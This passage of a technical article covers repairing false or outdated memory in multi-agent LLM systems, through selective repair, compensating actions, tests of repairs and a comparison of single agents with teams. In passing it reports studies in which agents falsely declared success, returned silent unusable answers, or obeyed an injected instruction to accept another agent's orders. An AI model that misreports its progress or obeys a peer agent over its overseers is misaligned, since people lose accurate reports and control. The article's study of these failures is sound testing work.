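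Zhao and colleagues compared deleting only the affected items with repairing them. The table shows their results on ToolBench, a set of tool-using tasks, after corrections to stored items.

| Policy | Repairable items back in use | Repair work | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | None | −2.78 |
| Delete all affected items | 0% | None | −1.96 |
| Try every possible repair | 48.8% | 1.00 | −1.05 |
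| MemoRepair's selection | 45.1% | 0.57 | −1.11 |

Repair did better than deletion, and choosing what to repair saved nearly half the work with little loss of benefit. The task score needs some caution because Zhao and colleagues calculated it by penalizing the missing and outdated items that each task would use, so deletion was bound to beat doing nothing. The score does not measure how much damage a false belief does in practice. Repair was less successful when the original item had been deleted rather than corrected. On a second set of tasks, even attempting every repair restored only 5.5% of the repairable items after a deletion.

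To choose what to repair, MemoRepair gives each item a value $w_i$ and a repair cost $c_i$, and looks for the selection that maximises

$$\sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the system repairs item $i$ and 0 if it does not, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. It can repair an item only if it also repairs everything that item needs. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5, and the spending forecast has a value of 5 and a cost of 4, for a net gain of 3. It needs a spending summary that has a value of 1 and also costs 4, for a net loss of 1. The summary is not worth repairing for its own sake, but repairing both gives a gain of 2.

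Repaired items also have to pass a check before agents can use them again. Checking only that an item had the right format let through 88.6% of the outdated content, and running only task tests let through 29.8%. MemoRepair's full set of checks let through none, though a real store will contain errors that no one has written a check for.

Whether to repair the memory or start over depends mostly on the quality of the provenance. If the links are good and the memory took months to build, repair is worth the effort. If there are few links and agents can easily collect the information again, starting over is probably safer. A team can also combine the two by taking the whole store offline, restoring the entries whose sources it can verify, and leaving the rest in an archive.

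Neither option is enough if someone has trained a model on the affected records, because the error is then in the model's weights too. When Zhao and colleagues tested such a model, withdrawing the stored items did little to suppress what it had learned, and retraining the model to suppress it still left 83.4% of actions using outdated stored items. They fixed most of the problem only when they did both.

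### Undoing actions outside the system

The monitor order is now the main thing left to correct. No checkpoint can reverse it, but a second action may cancel its effect.

Database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this approach in 1987 in a paper called *Sagas*. They divided a long job into steps $T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n$ and gave each step a compensating action $C_i$ that undoes its effect. If the job fails after step $j$, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse:

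$$T_1,\ T_2,\ \ldots,\ T_j,\ C_j,\ \ldots,\ C_2,\ C_1$$

To buy a monitor, a system might reserve $150, place the order, and email the employee who asked for it. To reverse these steps, the system emails a correction, cancels the order, and then releases the money. If it released the money first, another agent could spend it, and the shop might then refuse to cancel the order.

Compensating for an action doesn't undo all its effects. The employee has already read the first email, and the shop may charge a cancellation fee. Other agents can also see the intermediate results. An accountant agent that read the total before the cancellation will have a wrong figure, which the investigator has to add to the list of copies. A compensating action can also time out, so it needs a request identifier, as the original did.

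*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to planning by several agents. It combines compensating actions with saved checkpoints and separate agents that check the others' work. According to Yang and colleagues, it could correctly revise its plans when circumstances changed, while ordinary language models failed to. The result is encouraging, but it does not show how often the compensating actions would work with real shops or banks.

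Ding and colleagues point out that the method requires a compensating action written for each step and a system that can reconstruct the original state. Neither helps with an irreversible action, such as revealing a secret. They found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, including systems that can only revert a stored fact. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

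The team also has to decide which actions to reverse. It should reverse only those the agent would not have been allowed to take if it had used the correct value. For example, if an agent bought a $40 keyboard while it believed there was no spending limit, but the price was within the actual limit, the purchase does not need to be reversed.

### Restarting without bringing the error back

Rerunning a failed task without correcting the false note usually repeats the error, even though it is the quickest way to restart. If random connection problems make a task fail one time in ten, three independent attempts will all fail only once in a thousand. But when the false note causes the failure, the agent reads the same note on every attempt, so the third attempt is about as likely to fail as the first.

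A retry therefore needs a different input. Shah and Kathrotia suggest using the audit record to choose a checkpoint from before the error entered. Telling the agent what went wrong can also help. Yang and colleagues note that a bare "retry" message adds little overhead, while details of the conflict let the agent adapt if the model is good enough to use them.

Sending every agent a correction won't reliably fix the error either. The message will reach most of the running agents, but one may act on the old claim before reading it, and agents can hold on to established beliefs despite a correction. The bigger problem is that the message goes into the agents' current contexts, while the false claim is also in stored summaries. When the next session starts, the harness loads the summary and not the message. Compaction can have the same effect within a session if it drops the correction. An agent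 created next week will never have received the message.

The correction therefore has to go into every store that agents read when they start. After repairing the stores, the harness should give each agent a new context built from them instead of adding a correction to the old one. It can begin with the read-only agents and keep the shared memory closed to writes until those agents have run without repeating the false claim.

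Keeping the retired note in an archive that agents cannot read, along with the reason it was wrong, also helps. The harness can then compare new entries with it and hold any that make the same claim. If such an entry appears after the restart, some copy of the error has survived, and the investigator should find where the agent read it as well as delete the new entry.

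## Testing the repair and deciding whether fewer agents would do

A test of a repair has to recreate the conditions that caused the failure. A few days without a failure after a restart don't show that the repair worked, because those conditions may not have recurred. The tester should run the unrepaired system through the test first, since a test that the old version passes cannot detect the fault.

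| Arrangement | Test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Single assistant | Change a fact between sessions, then change it back | Every answer and action uses the current value, and unrelated facts stay the same |
| Tool-using agent | Force repeated compactions, then give the agent a reason to break each rule | Every rule is in the context after every compaction, and the agent follows it without refusing permitted actions |
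| Pipeline | Send one request that needs approval and one that doesn't | The handoff keeps the missing approval as a reason to stop, and the agents carry out only the permitted request |
| Concurrent agents | Vary how often the agents change the same file | No change disappears and no total exceeds its limit, however often they overlap |
| Swarm | Plant a harmless false note, then correct it | The note dies out, and no agent uses it after the correction, even in a new session |

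To test the assistant, the user sets a $500 limit in one session, lowers it to $300 in the next, and reports spending $120. In a third session, the assistant should say that $180 is left. The user then raises the limit back to $500, and the answer should become $380. Without this last step, a system that always uses the lower limit would pass. The tester should also request a $250 purchase each time, to check that the assistant obeys the limit as well as recalls it.

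To test a compaction repair, the developer can lower the threshold that triggers compaction, so that a short test includes as many compactions as a long job. Salle and colleagues had a model read each summary and list the missing rules. The developer needs to repeat the test after changing models, because the same harness can affect them differently. When the harness removed old reasoning before summarising, GPT-5.4's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's did not fall.

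A model can also fail to follow a rule that is in its context. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) gave a small open model arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. From the shortest length to the longest, the share of wrong answers rose only from 5.5% to 6.0%, but the share of replies that left out a required answer line rose from 0% to 25.5%. A tester should therefore place the rule far from the request and score compliance with it separately from task accuracy.

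Checking only a pipeline's final result can miss a damaged handoff if the result is safe, or miss a bad result that looks fine. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, 75% of failures were silent, meaning the system reported no error and returned a plausible but unusable answer.

Testers can also damage the state deliberately, as engineers do with other distributed systems. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes MAS-FIRE, a tool that injects 15 kinds of fault, including lost memories and ambiguous instructions. In one test, the injected fault was an instruction to accept another agent's instructions unconditionally. GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness and the weaker DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%, apparently because GPT-5 followed the bad instruction more faithfully. Switching to a stronger model therefore doesn't remove the need to repeat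 the test.

With concurrent agents, the tester can run the tasks three times, with none, half and then all of them changing the same file. If failures are just as common with no overlap, conflicts probably aren't the cause. The tester should also record the time taken, because a lock can prevent every conflict by making the agents take turns, which can slow them down.

The tester plants a false note in a copy of the system. The note should make a claim that is easy to recognise and has no outside effect, such as an invented catalogue number. After each round, the tester counts the agents that have started to repeat or use the number and those that have dropped it. A run without the note shows whether agents produce the number anyway. Before the correction, each agent that has picked up the number should spread it to fewer than one new agent on average.

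Counting the agents that drop the claim matters because even teams that reach the right answer make mistakes. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 debates that ended with the right answer. Agents held on to a wrong framing of the problem in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. Part of that gap is true by definition, since a debate that ends with the wrong answer has not recovered from its mistakes.

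### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a repaired agent breaks no rule in $n$ independent runs. The highest violation rate $p$ that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the rate that would produce $n$ clean runs only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

In Chen's compaction experiments, each model had 27 runs per condition. If a model had no violations in 27 runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 10.5%. The seven models together had 189 runs per condition, and if none of those had a violation, the true rate could be as high as about 1.6%.

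The lower figure holds only if every model has the same violation rate. If one model broke rules in 10% of runs and the other six never did, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no violations in its 27 runs. A developer who uses only one of the models should rely on the 10.5% figure.

The 27 runs also covered only nine tasks, with three attempts at each. If attempts at the same task nearly always end the same way, they provide little more information than nine runs would, and nine runs would be consistent with a rate of up to 28%. Adding new tasks is better than repeating old ones.

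If the unrepaired system failed in 5% of runs, it would still pass 27 in a row about a quarter of the time, so 27 clean runs are weak evidence that the repair worked. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 clean runs, or 473 runs if one of them contains a violation. The tester should choose the number of runs in advance, because a faulty system can also pass a short test if the test is repeated often enough.

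Even a 1% violation rate means ten violations in 1,000 purchases. For a spending limit, it makes more sense to enforce the rule in the harness and test that code than to run the model thousands of times.

### Making a rare conflict happen

Some conflicts occur only when two agents act within the same few seconds. If such a conflict occurs once in 1,000 runs, the tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This assumes the test has the same timing as real use. On a quiet test machine, the agents may act in nearly the same order every time, and a slow shop or a busy server can later produce an order that never came up in testing.

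The tester should therefore control the order. The harness holds every read and write of shared state until the test releases it. If two agents each read a balance and then write a new one, their four steps can occur in

$$\frac{4!}{2!\,2!} = 6$$

different orders. In two of these, one agent finishes before the other starts. In the other four, both agents read before either writes, so one update is lost. Six controlled runs cover every order, although the tester should repeat each one if the model's choices vary.

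The number of possible step orders grows quickly as agents and steps are added. Three agents with two steps each can run in 90 different orders, and two agents with ten steps each can run in 184,756. The test should control only the steps that touch shared state, and begin with the order that caused the original failure.

For the two $200 purchases, the tester pauses both agents after they have read the $300 balance, then lets their orders through in each possible sequence. The repair passes if the shop receives exactly one order, the database shows $100 left, and the agent whose order was refused reports that. If the repair uses a lock, some sequences become impossible, which also counts as a pass.

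Controlled tests cover only the failures that someone has thought of. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that individually safe agents may not be safe together, and recommend increasing the system's exposure to real consequences in stages. A purchasing system might start with simulated shops, then read live prices without buying, and finally buy with a $20 limit.

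### How often teams of agents fail

Handoffs, conflicts and spreading errors each need their own tests. A single agent avoids most of these problems, so a developer should ask whether the task needs several agents before testing for them all.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the best-known catalogue of multi-agent failures. The team collected 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Six experts studied about 150 traces and developed a list of 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking the result. Three annotators then refined the definitions until their agreement reached 0.88, where 1 is perfect. A model labelled the full set, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

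The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. Five of the 14 modes directly concern memory or state:

| Failure mode | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|
| Repeating a completed step | 15.7% |
| Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| Unexpectedly restarting a conversation | 2.2% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Withholding information | 0.85% |

Together they make up about 23% of the recorded failures. Another 12.4% came from agents that didn't recognise that the task was complete, which may also be a failure to track state. The labels describe behaviour, though, and an agent may repeat a step without having forgotten anything. (All the modes in the misalignment group add up to about 32%, less than the 36.9% that Yang and colleagues cite.)

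MAST has no matching single-agent runs, so these figures do not show that one agent would have done better. The models are also old, mostly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Design did matter, since adding a check of the overall goal to one system raised its success rate by 15.6% with the same model.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) later applied MAST to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. They found an average of 2.6 failure modes per trace with Gemini-3-Flash and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. The agents often wrongly declared success or lost track of whether they had finished, so the researchers recommend using code to determine when to stop, based on evidence such as a cleared alert.

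Pitre and colleagues ran debates with open models, and 3,543 of 7,300 tasks (49%) ended with a wrong answer. Increasing a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but giving agents a search tool cut them from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require several facts. These results do not cover the flagship models of late 2026.

### How errors grow under each structure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison with a single agent. It covers 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, including 180 on four benchmarks for which costs were also tracked. Every structure had the same tools and total computing budget.

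The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. *Independent* agents work alone, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. *Centralised* agents report to an orchestrator, *decentralised* agents debate each other, and agents in *hybrid* teams do both.

| Structure | Success rate | Turns per task | Error growth in traces | Omissions of earlier information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
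| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 15.8–25.2% |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 24.1% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 11.2% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 8.3% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | Not reported |

The error growth of 17.2 estimates how much extra work coordination failures created, based on the tokens in the traces. It does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues put the growth in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Calculated from the average success rates in the table, that growth is 63.0/53.4, or 1.18, for independent agents and about 1.0 for the other teams. Error growth in the traces did not reliably predict success once the researchers accounted for other factors.

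The omissions are more relevant to memory. Centralised teams were the least likely to leave earlier information unused, probably because the orchestrator brought the findings together. But their average success rate was no higher than a single agent's, and they took almost four times as many turns.

The averages combine very different results from different tasks. On financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read company filings while others studied news and operations. On planning in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent, which could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. The teams assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the inventory, and the messages used up their budget.

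Adding agents generally stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This was the study's most robust finding, but decentralised teams still gained 5.6% on office tasks, where a single agent scored 62.9%. The strongest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models will pass 45% on more tasks, so there will probably be fewer tasks where a team helps.

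### One record or several contexts

The main argument for one agent is that it keeps everything in a single record. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express this with a result from information theory. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ the full context, and $M$ a message that an agent writes from that context. Then

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

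where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message cannot reveal more about the answer than the context it came from. This assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly, and it does not cover a second agent that finds new information.

Tran and Kiela gave one agent and several kinds of team the same number of tokens for reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best kind of team 38.0%. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the best kind of team averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. One agent usually seems to match a team on these questions, while using fewer tokens.

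Real agents do not use long contexts perfectly, which is the best reason to divide the work. Anchan and Sen compare two costs. A single agent becomes less reliable as its context grows, while a team loses something at each handoff. Suppose each step adds $k$ tokens, each token adds $\lambda$ to the cost of errors, a handoff costs $h$, and its summary is $s$ tokens long. If a new agent takes over at every step of an $L$-step task, dividing the work is better when

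$$\underbrace{\lambda k\,\frac{L(L-1)}{2}}_{\text{cost of the growing context}} > \underbrace{(L-1)(h + \lambda s)}_{\text{cost of the handoffs}}$$

The left side grows with the square of the task's length, while the right side grows only in proportion to the length. In Anchan and Sen's example, an agent checks a ledger in which each transaction adds 400 tokens. With a 300-token summary, $\lambda = 0.000005$ and $h = 0.02$, dividing the work becomes worthwhile at the 22nd transaction. Handing over after every transaction is wasteful, and the best plan gives each agent four or five.

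They also measured both costs for a small open model and predicted that a team of agents handling five transactions each would start to outperform a single agent at about ten transactions in total. The team did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They did not test shorter ledgers, so the experiment confirms that the team does better on long ledgers but not that its advantage begins at about ten transactions. It also covers only one model and one kind of task.

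A single agent that compacts its context also faces this trade-off, because it has to continue from a summary, just as an agent receiving a handoff does. When a task outgrows one context window, it is therefore worth comparing a single agent with a team before concluding that the task needs a team.

Several agents can also work in parallel and check each other. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that well-configured teams got more from the same computing power than single-agent methods. But checks help less when agents make the same mistakes. If each agent is wrong 5.5% of the time and the correlation between their errors is 0.12, Anchan and Sen's simplest model gives a floor of

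$$0.12 \times 0.055 \approx 0.7\%$$

which no number of extra votes can reduce. Agents that run on the same model and read the same false note may have a much higher correlation. A checker that consults the finance record is worth more than five that reread the note.

Whether a team does better than one agent also depends on how the team is designed. Anchan and Sen cite an audit in which experts divided a task with long price tables among specialised agents. This raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 and increased the cost by only 16%. Teams designed by automated frameworks gained at most 6.6 points. Geng and Neubig's coding team also did better than one agent when each engineer had a separate copy of the code. The choice of model also affects the result. In *WybeCoder* (2026), a system for writing verified code, dividing the work helped Gemini-3 but hurt GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models.

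### Matching the arrangement to the task

| Feature of the task | Favours one agent | Favours several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Separable work | Each step depends on the one before | The parts have their own inputs and tests |
| Shared files | Most steps change the same files | Agents mostly read, or change separate files |
| Reversible actions | Mistakes are hard to undo, as with payments | Someone can discard a bad draft or copy |
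| Length | The work fits comfortably in one context window | The work is longer, and each part needs only a short handoff |
| Checking | Code can check the result | A second agent can consult different evidence |

When the features conflict, several agents can read and report while only one makes changes. This keeps most of the benefit of parallel reading and prevents agents from overwriting each other's work. The agent that makes changes still depends on the reports, so the developer has to test the handoffs.

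The developer should then compare the repaired team with a single agent on the same real tasks, using the same model, tools and total token budget. The tasks that only one of them completes help show which is better. For example, the single agent might complete 15 tasks that the team fails, while the team completes 5 that the single agent fails. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The developer should also count broken rules and duplicate actions.

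One agent is enough to buy the monitor. The order log, the current limit and a shop's listings fit easily in one context, each step depends on the one before, and a payment is hard to undo. If the company wanted prices from 40 suppliers, several agents could read the catalogues at the same time and return each price with its source. One agent would still place the order, after the harness had reserved the money.
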